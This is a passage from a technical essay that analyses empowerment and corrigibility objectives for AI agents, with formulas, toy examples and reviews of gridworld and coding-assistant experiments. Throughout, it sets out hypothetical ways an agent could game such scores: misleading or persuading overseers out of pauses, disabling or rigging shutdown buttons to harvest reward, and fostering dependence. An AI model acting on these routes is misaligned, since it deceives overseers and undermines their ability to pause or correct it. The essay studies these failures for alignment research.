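The penalty would apply to the wards' false expectations only while they remained false. Once every ward has joined, each is right to expect the others' participation. The same thing can happen with a pause. Ten overseers might each be willing to ask for one if they thought a colleague shared their worry. The agent tells each of them that the other nine are satisfied, so nobody asks. All ten correctly expect their colleagues to stay silent, so the penalty for false beliefs about behaviour is zero, even though they are wrong about their colleagues' opinions.

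The penalty also doesn't cover beliefs about anything except behaviour. An agent could therefore exaggerate the harm a pause would do and avoid the penalty, as long as it told the truth about what everyone else would do.

### Paying the agent to make people content

If the trouble is that the score ignores what people want, the obvious repair is the version of individual power with learned weights on the goals. Heitzig and Potham propose it as a middle course between their agent and one that tries to infer and serve people's goals:

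$$I^{w}_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g\in\mathcal G} w(g)\,C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Here $w(g)$ is the current probability that the overseer holds goal $g$, and the probabilities add up to 1. The highest possible score is therefore 0 bits, reached when the overseer is sure to get whatever they want. The table compares this score with ordinary individual power, using figures from the two formulas.

| Buttons that work | What the overseer wants | Individual power | Want-weighted score |
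|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Each result equally often | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Only "continue" | Each result equally often | 0 bits | −2 bits |
| Only "continue" | Always "continue" | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| All four | Always "continue" | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Under the want-weighted score, an agent that has broken three buttons can recover the 2 bits it lost by persuading the overseer to want only the one result still available. Repairing the buttons would raise the score by the same amount, so the agent picks whichever is easier.

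Efficacy, a statistic that a company could gather from its logs, has the same weakness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define it as the probability that a person achieves the goal they are pursuing within a set period. If shutdown is the only one of the panel's four goals that overseers can't achieve, and they pursue all four equally often, efficacy is 75 per cent. If the agent talks everyone out of wanting a shutdown, efficacy rises to 100 per cent even though the button is still broken.

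Heitzig and Potham suggest adjusting how quickly the agent learns and unlearns people's goals. Slow learning delays the reward for persuasion. Suppose the weights move 1 per cent of the way towards the overseer's current wants at each step, and the agent discounts the future by 0.99 per step. If reward is proportional to the change in the weights, persuasion earns the agent about half the reward it would with instant learning. At 0.1 per cent per step, it earns about 9 per cent as much. But the agent is then equally slow to recognise an honest change of mind.

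In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), Isaiah Berlin corrected the same defect in his earlier account of freedom, which had defined freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person desires. Under that definition, a tyrant could make his subjects freer by training them out of the desires he had decided not to satisfy. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on how many doors are open, including doors a person doesn't want to walk through.

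Individual power, like Berlin's account of freedom, counts options whether or not the person wants them. It falls from 2 bits to 0 when the agent breaks three buttons, and persuading the overseer not to want those buttons doesn't restore it. Counting unwanted options therefore solves the problem of the contented prisoner. It doesn't solve the case in the last row of the table, where every button works but the agent has persuaded the overseer not to use three of them. Having the options may be enough to make someone free, which was Berlin's concern, but an off-switch protects people only if someone presses it when they should.

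In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster studied how people come to want only what they can have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. He called preferences formed this way adaptive. He argued that when a person is free to do something and equally free not to, a lack of alternatives can't be what makes them want it. An overseer with four working buttons has that freedom, so if they always want the agent to continue, a lack of alternatives isn't the cause. The agent could still have shaped that preference through conversation.

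In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Philip Pettit used Berlin's own argument against him. If people can't make themselves free by adjusting their desires to suit their jailer, Pettit argued, they also can't do it by charming the jailer into leaving the doors open. He argued that in both cases their options depend on someone else's goodwill, and that freedom requires that nobody have the power to close the doors at will.

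The objection fits an agent that controls its own pause button well if, as Heitzig and Potham predict, the agent keeps the button enabled only while pauses are rare. Overseers who understand this have a reason to press the button less often than they would like, so as not to lose it, even if the agent never communicates with them. They would not have this reason if the agent could not disable the button, though it could still argue against pausing.

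### Advice that looks like manipulation

An overseer should sometimes change their mind because of what the agent tells them. Suppose they are about to pause the prescription service, and the agent points out that a nurse is halfway through calculating a dose. Most overseers would want to know that and would wait.

The agent could instead give a true but selective list of past pauses, including twelve that caused trouble and leaving out forty that caused none. Or it could invent an emergency. If each message lowers the share of time paused from 20 per cent to zero, each earns the agent the same 0.2 bits in the earlier example. A rule against false statements would stop the invented emergency but not the selective list.

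Language models can change people's minds in conversation. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a model instructed to talk them out of it. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model was not rewarded for human power, so the experiment does not show that an empowerment objective produces persuasion, though it makes the ability to persuade plausible. A ban on changing minds would be too broad, since many people would consider these conversations a service.

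One possible test is whether the overseer would still accept the change after learning exactly how the agent brought it about. An overseer who finds out about the forty missing cases will probably object. But the test fails if the agent has changed the overseer's standards. An overseer who has come to believe that people should never interrupt a capable machine may read the full transcript and approve of all of it.

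Carroll, Foote, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's preferences can change over time, and the AI's actions can influence how they change. They compared eight ways of defining a good outcome for such a person. Every one either gave the AI a reason to exert influence that the person might not want, or made it too cautious to be useful. They suggest there may be no straightforward solution.

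Suppose that on Monday an overseer wants to switch an agent off, and by Tuesday the agent has persuaded them to let it keep running. Judging the agent by Tuesday's wishes rewards it for the persuasion. Judging it by Monday's wishes removes that reward, but also holds the overseer to a view they may have dropped for good reasons. Requiring approval under both days' wishes would prevent the agent from acting on any honest correction that the overseer would have rejected on Monday.

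People's wishes about what they want complicate matters further. Harms gives the example of someone who would like to want to exercise but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange their brain to create that desire. An agent that acted on the wish and ignored the distrust would be manipulating them with their partial consent. Harms thinks a correctable agent should follow the person's instructions, even if the distrust is unjustified.

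### Penalising drift in the overseer's values

Harms's own proposal for discouraging manipulation compares the overseer's values with those they would have had if the agent had done nothing:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=\text{empowerment}(\pi)\times\mathrm{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_0$ is a policy of doing nothing, and $P(V\mid\pi)$ gives the probability of each set of values the overseer might end up with under $\pi$. The similarity term is 1 when the two distributions match and 0 when they do not overlap. Harms multiplies the terms to avoid deciding how much empowerment a given change in values is worth. He mentions $e^{-D}$ as one similarity measure, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

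Whether an agent is penalized for manipulating its overseer depends on what counts as a value. If $V$ covers only deep and lasting values, such as caring about patients, an agent can exaggerate the danger of a pause without penalty, because the overseer still cares about patients as much as before but now has a false belief about what would help them.

If $V$ also covers the wish to pause the agent, the penalty falls on honest warnings. Suppose the overseer would want a pause with probability 20 per cent if the agent did nothing. The agent discovers that it is leaking patient records and says so, and the probability rises to 90 per cent. The similarity term is then about 0.32, so the agent loses two-thirds of its score for the confession. Talking the overseer down from 20 per cent to 1 per cent gives a similarity of about 0.83, a far smaller loss. (Harms does not work through these cases.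 The figures apply his suggested measure to a simple choice between wanting a pause and not wanting one.)

The penalty stops the agent from completely removing the overseer's wish to pause, at least in the example where doing so raised average power from 2.8 bits to 3.0. If average power stands in for Harms's empowerment term, reducing the wish to 1 per cent gives about $2.99\times 0.83\approx 2.5$, which is worse than leaving the overseer alone.

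Small nudges still raise the agent's score, though, because the gain from persuasion rises in proportion to the shift in the overseer's wishes, while the penalty for a small shift rises with its square. The agent does best by talking the overseer out of about a quarter of their pauses, which lowers the chance of a pause from 20 per cent to about 15 per cent. This incurs only a small penalty and raises the agent's score from 2.80 to 2.83.

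Harms himself worries that the penalty discourages the agent from helping people improve their values in ways they would welcome, even through a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy. He also worries that if the agent has already influenced someone, it may gain by making them unlearn what they learned.

It also can't properly defend people against manipulation by others. Suppose a fraudster would have persuaded the overseer to abandon all safety checks, and the agent blocks the fraudster's messages. The overseer's values now differ from those they would have had, so the agent is penalized. Harms points out that in the extreme, the agent might make the two sets of values match again by doing the fraudster's persuading itself.

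A similar difficulty can arise because overseers would presumably switch off an idle agent and build another. If that second AI would have reshaped their values, the penalty pushes the real agent to reshape them in the same direction.

To avoid these distant comparisons, Harms suggests asking only what the overseer would value if the agent froze for a moment. An agent could then protect someone from a fraudster over many months, because a one-minute freeze would hardly change that person's values. But the shorter comparison also fails to penalise gradual persuasion. In the pause example, suppose the agent repeats its most profitable nudge and the baseline resets each time. The overseer's wish to pause falls from 20 per cent to 15, then 11, then 8, and after ten rounds it is below 1 per cent. Harms combines the short comparison with an agent that cares mainly about the present, which would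 have less reason to start nudging. But if each round benefits the agent as it happens, it would still have a reason to nudge the overseer.

A reader of Harms's proposal suggested that each instruction should allow the agent a normal amount of influence over the person giving it. Someone who asks the agent to teach them philosophy expects to change their mind about a few things, and the agent should neither prevent this nor push for more. Harms liked the idea but saw that an agent could use this influence badly, for instance by letting a propagandist shape the person's values in exchange for resources. Both the amount and the kind of influence would have to be normal for the task, and nobody has a formula for that.

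Harms has since withdrawn his formula because of a separate flaw in how it measures power. To deal with manipulation, he would rather train an agent on examples than on an equation. The designers would start with a narrow set of tasks, collect cases of manipulation that hardly anyone would dispute, and train the agent to stay passive outside those tasks. This avoids the false precision of an equation, but if the people who choose the examples disagree about what manipulation is, luck will determine how the agent extends them to new cases.

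### Keeping some overseers out of the conversation

A designer can replace part of the imagined comparison with a real one by keeping a few overseers from talking with the agent. They would read independent records of its work and decide, in the same situations as their colleagues, whether to ask for a pause. If the overseers who talk with the agent ask for pauses much less often, somebody should find out why.

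This comparison is practical when pauses are as common as in the running example. If isolated overseers ask for a pause in 20 per cent of cases and the others in 10 per cent, about 200 decisions from each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Shutdowns are rarer, and if the rates were 0.2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, each group would need to make about 23,500 decisions. Staged incidents could supply some of these, provided the agent could not recognise them as staged.

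A gap between the groups would not prove manipulation, because the overseers who talk with the agent may know more about its work. People would still have to read the conversations to judge whether the agent manipulated anyone. But if the isolated overseers have their own switch, they can stop the agent during that review. They will sometimes stop it by mistake because they lack information the agent could have given them.

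## Scores that subtract a baseline

The isolated overseers provide a baseline for judging the agent's influence. A designer can also build a baseline into the score by rewarding the agent for the difference between the overseer's power now and their power in the baseline case.

One reason to subtract a baseline is to make a score of zero mean that the overseer has no power, because their actions change nothing. Another is to credit the agent only for what it adds. If the overseer had 2 bits of power before the agent arrived and has 3 now, the agent deserves credit for 1 bit at most.

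A score can have a zero point even if no baseline is subtracted. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, for example, someone who can bring about exactly one goal for certain has a score of 0 bits.

### How the agent can lower what the designer subtracts

Suppose the baseline is what the overseer could do without the agent at the time of scoring. If the overseer has 3 bits of options with the agent and 2 without it, the agent scores 1. If the agent then lets the overseer's skills decay until they have 0 bits without it, it scores 3, although the overseer has gained nothing. This measure therefore rewards the agent for making people dependent on it.

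The designer could instead subtract the 2 bits recorded before the agent arrived, which the agent can't change. But subtracting 2 bits from every option's score doesn't change their ranking. It doesn't affect Heitzig and Potham's soft maximisation either, because their rule depends only on differences between scores. A fixed baseline matters only if the designer then uses the result in another calculation, such as multiplying it by Harms's penalty for value drift. In the earlier pause example, if the designer subtracts 2 bits before multiplying, the agent scores highest by talking the overseer out of about three-fifths of their pauses, instead of a quarter.

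Fixed baselines are more useful for measurement. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* defines a bystander's loss as the gap between their empowerment under a fixed reference assistant and under the trained one. The trained assistant can't change that gap by altering the reference.

Comparing the overseer's success with chance can also go wrong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a statistic that compares how often people achieve the goal they pursue, $\bar P$, with how often a goal picked at random would happen to be met, $q$:

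$$d(\bar P\,\|\,q)=\bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{q}+(1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-q}$$

Suppose each button on the control panel works 75 per cent of the time and otherwise triggers one of the other three results. Then $q$ is 25 per cent and the statistic is 0.79 bits. If the agent changes the panel so that a failed press does nothing useful at all, $q$ falls to about 19 per cent and the statistic rises to 1.07 bits. The buttons work no more often than before. (The example is not in the paper, whose authors intend the statistic for monitoring and not for training.)

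An agent can also earn reward by reducing its overseers' power and then restoring it. If the designer rewards every increase in power since the previous step and ignores decreases, the agent can unplug the shutdown button without penalty, earn 0.42 bits by plugging it back in, and repeat. If the designer also counts decreases, the loss from unplugging the button cancels the gain from plugging it back in.

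This is harder to stop when the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on that step. The agent could rig the shutdown wire to fall out unless the agent holds it in place. Holding it then earns 0.42 bits on every step. Even if the agent loses 0.42 bits once by rigging the wire, it can expect about 41 bits in return with a discount factor of 0.99.

Rewarding the level of power avoids rewarding repairs. Heitzig and Potham's long-term score also penalises swings in power. With its inequality and uncertainty parameters set to 1, and ignoring the discount, an overseer whose power alternates between 1 and 3 bits counts the same as one with a steady 1.68 bits, which is below the average of 2.

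### Starting state, inaction or step by step

Research on side effects has compared baselines more carefully. In that research, the agent has an ordinary task, and the designer subtracts a penalty for how far it moves the world from the baseline. The penalty favors a small difference from the baseline, while a reward for adding power favors a large one, but a poor baseline creates bad incentives in both cases.

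*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three baselines in small simulated worlds. The simplest is the starting state. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once they eat it, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent judged against that state has a reason to take the sushi off the belt before it reaches them. An agent judged against its overseer's original panel would likewise have a reason to stop the overseer from retiring a button they no longer wanted.

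Heitzig and Potham mention using the starting level of long-term human power as a constraint, so that the agent could pursue some other aim as long as that power never fell below that level. They warn that this constraint might be impossible to satisfy. For instance, if a fire destroyed the hospital's paper records, the agent might have no permitted action left.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, the agent isn't penalized for the eaten sushi, but it can have a reason to undo what it was rewarded for doing. Krakovna and colleagues reward an agent for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so a penalty for any departure from the baseline continues for as long as the vase survives. The agent does best by collecting its reward and then putting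 the vase back on the belt. An agent rewarded once for repairing a shutdown button could have the same reason to break it again.

Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't solve this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to do so during operation, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But in the vase example, a light penalty leads the agent to put the vase back, and a heavy one stops it from rescuing the vase at all.

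The step-by-step baseline asks what would have happened if the agent had done nothing just now, having acted as it did until then. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use it in attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Each action incurs its penalty once, so the agent has no reason to undo a rescue.

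A comparison over one step misses delayed effects. Suppose somebody will shut the agent down in two steps unless it disables the switch, and the only other goal on its list is to stay on. Waiting one step barely reduces its ability to stay on, because it could still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it now incurs a penalty of only 1. If the baseline were actually being shut down, the penalty would be 250 at the discount used in the experiments. The version of the agent that looked only one step ahead failed the off-switch test for this reason. Both papers fix this by predicting what would follow if the agent then did nothing for several more steps.

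Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses in the agent's abilities, because an agent that escapes shutdown is more capable than one that has stopped. Penalising gains makes sense there, but doing the same for the overseer's power would penalise the agent for helping the overseer.

### The flaw in Harms's formula

Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute according to 80,000 Hours, subtracted a baseline to set the zero point. He defined a person's power as the value achieved when their action follows their values, minus the value achieved when their action follows unrelated values.

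He illustrated this with a queen choosing her dinner. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time. If her servants follow her orders 70 per cent of the time, her power is about 31, and if they always follow them, it is about 57. If they ignore her orders and read her preferences from her body language, she always gets pizza, but her power is zero because her orders make no difference.

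To get this last result, Harms had to separate the values a person holds from the values their action expresses. Let $f(\text{held},\text{expressed})$ be the outcome the agent brings about. If actions reveal exactly which values produced them, his formula becomes

$$\text{power}=\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[\,v(f(v',v))-v(f(v',v'))\,\big]$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are sets of values drawn independently from a fixed distribution. In the positive half, the person holds $v'$ but acts on $v$, as if by mistake. In the subtracted half they both hold and act on $v'$. The formula judges both outcomes by $v$.

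The agent can raise its score by making the subtracted outcome terrible. It obeys when the action doesn't match the person's values, and ruins the world when it does. Take two equally likely sets of values, and let an outcome be worth 1 if it satisfies a set, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if the agent has ruined the world. (The numbers are added here.)

| How the two draws compare | Chance | Obedient agent | Ruinous agent |
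|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ and $v'$ are the same | 50% | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| $v$ and $v'$ differ | 50% | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Average score | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

When the draws are the same, the two halves of the score cancel no matter what the agent does, so ruining the world doesn't lower its score. When they differ, ruin in the subtracted half adds a point. With $N$ equally likely sets of values, obedience scores $1-1/N$ and the ruinous policy scores twice that, or more if the ruin is worse.

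The agent needs to obey only when people act against their own values, which is rare in deployment. If an overseer pressed "shut down" because they wanted a shutdown, the agent would cause ruin. Harms suggests that it could easily do this by making itself impossible to correct and then turning as much of the universe as possible into garbage.

The policy requires the agent to know what the person values independently of what they ask for. But Harms meant his formula to produce obedience even in an agent with perfect knowledge, and a capable agent could infer a lot about an overseer's values from their past behaviour.

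### Two patches

Harms considered two repairs. The obvious one is to drop the subtracted half and maximise the average value of outcomes when the agent acts on what people express. He worried that an agent given unclear orders would fall back on whatever values are most typical. If gathering power serves most sets of values, the agent might gather power until somebody made the order clearer.

His other patch keeps the subtraction but draws a third set of values, so that in both halves the person's action is unrelated to the values they hold. The agent then can't tell which half it is in by checking whether the action matches the values. Harms thought this would stop the agent from exploiting what people value, but he disliked the added complexity and the remaining minus sign, and doubted that the result captured what power means.

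The table applies all three formulas to the two-value example. In the last two rows, the agent can also produce an outcome that satisfies one set of values and is worth −1 to the other, or one that satisfies both. The figures follow from Harms's formulas but are not in his posts.

| What the agent does | Original formula | Subtraction dropped | Third set of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
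| Obeys on a mismatch, ruins the world on a match | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Obeys, and makes the result terrible for the other set of values | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ignores the person and satisfies both sets of values | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Both patches make ruin score less than obedience. But without the subtraction, an agent that ignores the overseer can score as well as one that obeys, which the zero point was meant to prevent. With the third set of values, the agent gains by making every order as harmful as possible to people who would have wanted something else. Harms noticed this second incentive in his original post and wrote that it probably needed more thought.

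He decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale. He still supports making correctability an AI system's only goal, because he thinks narrowly missing that goal might be recoverable, whereas narrowly failing to give a system human values could be catastrophic. In *0. CAST*, the first post in the series that proposed the formula, he writes that the most prudent course would be to stop work on more capable AI altogether, and he recommends correctability as the target for people who go ahead anyway. Jeremy Gillen, a former colleague, argues against him in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, doubting that aiming for correctability would make a superintelligent system behave better on an early attempt.

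### Why nobody caught the error

Harms had warned readers that the formula was certainly wrong in some way and had listed several faults, but not this one. None of the researchers who read his work seems to have noticed it either. He found it about a year later while working through a toy problem at someone else's request. He adds that few people had examined the mathematics and that, as far as he knows, none of his colleagues at the institute had vetted it seriously.

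He had asked which behaviour would score highest, but he reasoned about the two halves of the score separately. He assumed the agent couldn't do much damage to $v$ in the subtracted half, because there it sees only $v'$. But the agent doesn't need to know $v$ to do that damage if it can produce an outcome that almost everyone would hate.

A small search would have exposed the mistake. The two-value example has four combinations of held and expressed values and three basic outcomes, so there are $3^4=81$ possible policies. The ruinous policy scores higher than all the others.

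A similar mistake appears in Heitzig and Potham's appendix on corrupted agents, where reversing the sign of the long-term score makes corruption look good. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used AI for much of their checking. They report that Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the derivations and drafted the text, and that fresh copies of Claude and Google's Gemini then looked for errors. Checking this way takes less work, but copies of the same model may miss the same errors. They also published a script that outsiders can run to recompute the numbers.

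A fix can also work in a small example and fail in a larger one. One reader of Harms's retraction suggested subtracting only half as much. This works with two sets of values, where obedience scores 0.75 and ruin scores 0.5. With three sets, they tie. With four, obedience scores 0.875 and ruin scores 1. A designer who tested the fix only with two sets would have approved a formula that still rewards ruining the world.

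## Experiments with agents trained to empower people

Harms found his error by reasoning rather than by experiment. Other researchers have trained agents to empower people, mostly using substitutes for channel capacity because calculating it exactly is too slow in all but small worlds. Their results apply to the theoretical scores only where the substitute behaves like the score it replaces.

### Early substitutes for channel capacity

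In *AvE*, Du and colleagues repeatedly simulated a person acting at random for a fixed number of steps and rewarded the assistant for how widely the final states varied. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, this measures the diversity of final states, not channel capacity. Du and colleagues compared their assistant with others that guess the person's goal, and tested it with people steering a simulated spacecraft.

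The two can differ greatly. Variance depends on how far apart the results are, so a person equally likely to end up on either of two squares ten steps apart scores 25, while a person equally likely to end up on any of the eleven squares along that line scores only 10. Diversity also doesn't depend on who caused it. If the overseer presses buttons at random, an agent that ignores the control panel and picks one of its four behaviours at random produces results exactly as varied as those of an agent that obeys every press.

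Myers and colleagues avoided this second problem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They used learned representations to estimate the mutual information between a person's actions and later states, even in large worlds. They call this quantity effective empowerment, and unlike channel capacity, it depends on how the person tends to act.

The table compares the three quantities on the control panel. The figures for effective empowerment assume the overseer described earlier, who presses "continue" 97 per cent of the time. Variety is measured as the uncertainty about the result, in bits.

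| What the agent does | Variety of results under random presses | Effective empowerment | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every press | 2 bits | 0.24 bits | 2 bits |
| Continues when told to shut down, otherwise obeys | 1.5 bits | 0.16 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Ignores every press and acts at random | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An agent rewarded for variety loses no reward by ignoring its overseer. An agent rewarded for effective empowerment does lose some, but disconnecting an off-switch that the overseer seldom uses reduces its reward by only 0.08 bits, compared with 0.42 bits under channel capacity. Effective empowerment is easier to estimate in large worlds, but it gives little protection to controls that people seldom use.

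### The goal-based score in a gridworld

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained an agent on individual power itself. The environment was a small grid with a robot, one simulated human, a key and a locked door that only the robot could open. The human wanted to reach a square behind the door. The robot didn't know this, and its list of the human's possible goals contained every open square. It first learned how the human would act for each possible goal and then learned its own behaviour. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside to let the human through.

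If the door divides the grid into equal halves, unlocking it adds 1 bit to the score, ignoring the discount. The robot had to get out of the human's way to earn this bit, because the human could not walk through the robot. The experiment shows that an agent can discover a useful sequence of actions from this reward alone.

This grid was not a hard test of the score, though, because more reachable squares did mean more usable power. An agent rewarded for channel capacity would also have had a reason to open the door. The human had no misleading labels to read and no off-switch to press. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham leave scalable estimation and empirical validation to a companion paper.

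### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from gridworlds and simple games to a language model that suggests code while someone programs. Coding assistants often suggest a long block that starts well but then implements the wrong thing, which the programmer has to repair. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the predictable parts and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make.

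Their method, called Empower, starts with a finished program and picks a random point in it. A language model then estimates how probable the text after that point is, given the text before it. The method keeps the longest stretch that is probable enough:

$$i^*=\max\{i:\,-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program so far, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next $i$ tokens (words or pieces of words), $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability estimate, and $\eta$ is a threshold. The assistant then learns to produce that stretch and stop.

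Empowerment is measured here by the mutual information between a programmer's next token and the future text. This cannot exceed the uncertainty about that token. If the token is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant may as well type it. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give the programmer much influence. A variable's name is hard to predict and may recur throughout the program, yet changing it everywhere leaves the program's behaviour the same.

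Ellis and colleagues use a measure that differs considerably from channel capacity. They start from effective empowerment for a single token, replace it with an upper bound, and estimate the bound from one sample. The assistant learns by imitating training examples that were all chosen in advance. It never receives a reward for raising anyone's empowerment, so the training gives it no reason to look for ways to game the estimate.

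The assistant did well in simulation. Ellis and colleagues used 554 competitive programming problems, with Google's Gemma-3-27B-it simulating the human programmer. At each turn, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The researchers trained three small assistant models with Empower and compared them with untrained versions and with versions trained on stretches of fixed or random length. Empower gave the highest share of solved problems, raising it by an average of 192 per cent over one of the trained alternatives. It also had the best pass rate when Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct simulated the programmer.

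Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study, each working on a Python problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant used Empower, and the other was the same model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
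| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference corresponds to 14 out of 18 people. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Participants also rated Empower's suggestions as more relevant 61 per cent of the time, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

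The figures imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model, so people preferred the assistant that wrote less for them. They may have liked where it stopped, or just that it interrupted less. The simulation somewhat supports the first explanation, because assistants trained to stop after a fixed number of tokens solved fewer problems. But the two experiments used very different thresholds. In the simulation, $\eta$ was 0.32, which keeps stretches with a probability above 80 per cent, while in the human study it was 4, which keeps anything above about 6 per cent.

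In both experiments, the programmer could reject every suggestion. The code editor guaranteed that control, whatever the assistant had learned. Ellis and colleagues propose going further in other applications, with an assistant that predicts when a person would take an action and takes it automatically. For oversight this could be dangerous. Suppose an agent applied the same rule to the overseer who presses "continue" 97 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 0.32 it could press "continue" seven times in a row without asking, and with a threshold of 4 it could do so 91 times. There is a 94 per cent chance that the overseer would have pressed something else at least once in those 91 steps. (This example applies their rule to the control panel and is not in their paper.)

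### Helping one person at another's expense

A hospital robot that assists a nurse also shares the corridors with patients and other staff. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied how an assistant affects people it is not trying to help. They later revised the paper and retitled it *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

The researchers built Disempower-Grid, a collection of gridworlds containing an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and bystander are simulated people who follow planned paths to their goals. They are not competing and can both stand on the same goal square at once. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal and is rewarded only for the user's empowerment. The table describes four example grids.

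| What the assistant can do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Walk around, and push or pull the boxes next to it | It pushed a box into a hallway and trapped the bystander |
| Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | It helped the user less, but harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box without occupying a square itself | It still disempowered the bystander |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for four steps | It used the freeze more often as training went on |

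The harm in the first grid was avoidable. Yang and colleagues note that the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box. But once the box was in the hallway, the assistant had no reason to pull it back. The second grid suggests that limiting what an assistant can do may reduce its usefulness more than it reduces the damage.

These results held on average over five training runs and for four rewards. One was an estimate of empowerment and another was the variance from *AvE*. The other two, from Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022), were the number of states the user can reach and the uncertainty about which state the user will end up in.

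Disempowerment here means that the bystander has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the fixed reference assistant described earlier. In the example grids, Yang and colleagues also measured how often each person reached their goal. This is a useful check because a bystander's empowerment can fall even if they lose only options they would never use. The bystander's success fell along with their empowerment.

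The estimate of empowerment is cruder than the formula it stands for. The program tries each of a person's possible first moves and then has everyone move at random for the remaining steps. It calculates how much the first move reveals about where the person ends up. In an open grid with four directions, looking one step ahead gives 2 bits, the same as channel capacity. Looking two steps ahead gives only 1 bit, because the random second move hides part of the first. Channel capacity for two steps rises to $\log_2 9\approx 3.17$ bits, since the person can choose among nine squares. (These figures are worked out from the two definitions.)

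The bigger problem for oversight is that "everyone" includes the assistant, so in these simulations it responds to orders at random, even if it would reliably obey in reality. A door that opens when pushed can raise the estimate, but an assistant's willingness to open the door when asked cannot, so an agent trained on the estimate would get no reward for being willing to obey.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. They call an action a local trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, compared with another available action. Let $\eta$ now stand for how much more often, in total, the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does. Let $\epsilon_{\mathrm{out}}$ be the most that all the other differences between the two assistants could benefit the bystander. The bystander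 is worse off if

$$\eta\,\delta_B>\epsilon_{\mathrm{out}}$$

For example, ten extra trade-offs that each lose 0.2 bits outweigh any other benefit of less than 2 bits. Blocking a narrow passage can be such a trade-off, because the bystander can then reach fewer places. The proof essentially adds up losses and benefits for whatever behaviour the assistant is assumed to have, so it does not show whether training will produce an assistant that makes these trade-offs.

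How often the assistant disempowers the bystander depends on the layout. Yang and colleagues made 110 variations of the first example grid by moving the keys and goals, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't push the box there. The walls, boxes and starting positions never changed, so this strong evidence about one room is only weak evidence about others.

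In a separate and more informative set of 400 generated layouts, assistants rewarded for empowerment harmed the bystander in 27 to 56 per cent of environments, the range that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite. The revised paper also considers assistants that know the user's goal and are rewarded for making the user more likely to reach it. Including them widens the range to 27 to 96 per cent, so replacing empowerment with the user's actual goal does not guarantee safety for anyone else.

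These percentages don't estimate how often assistants would harm bystanders in real buildings. The program that generated the layouts put boxes around the user at the start and ensured that the bystander could reach their own goal, so the bystander always had freedom to lose when the assistant tried to free the user.

### Can the assistant empower both people?

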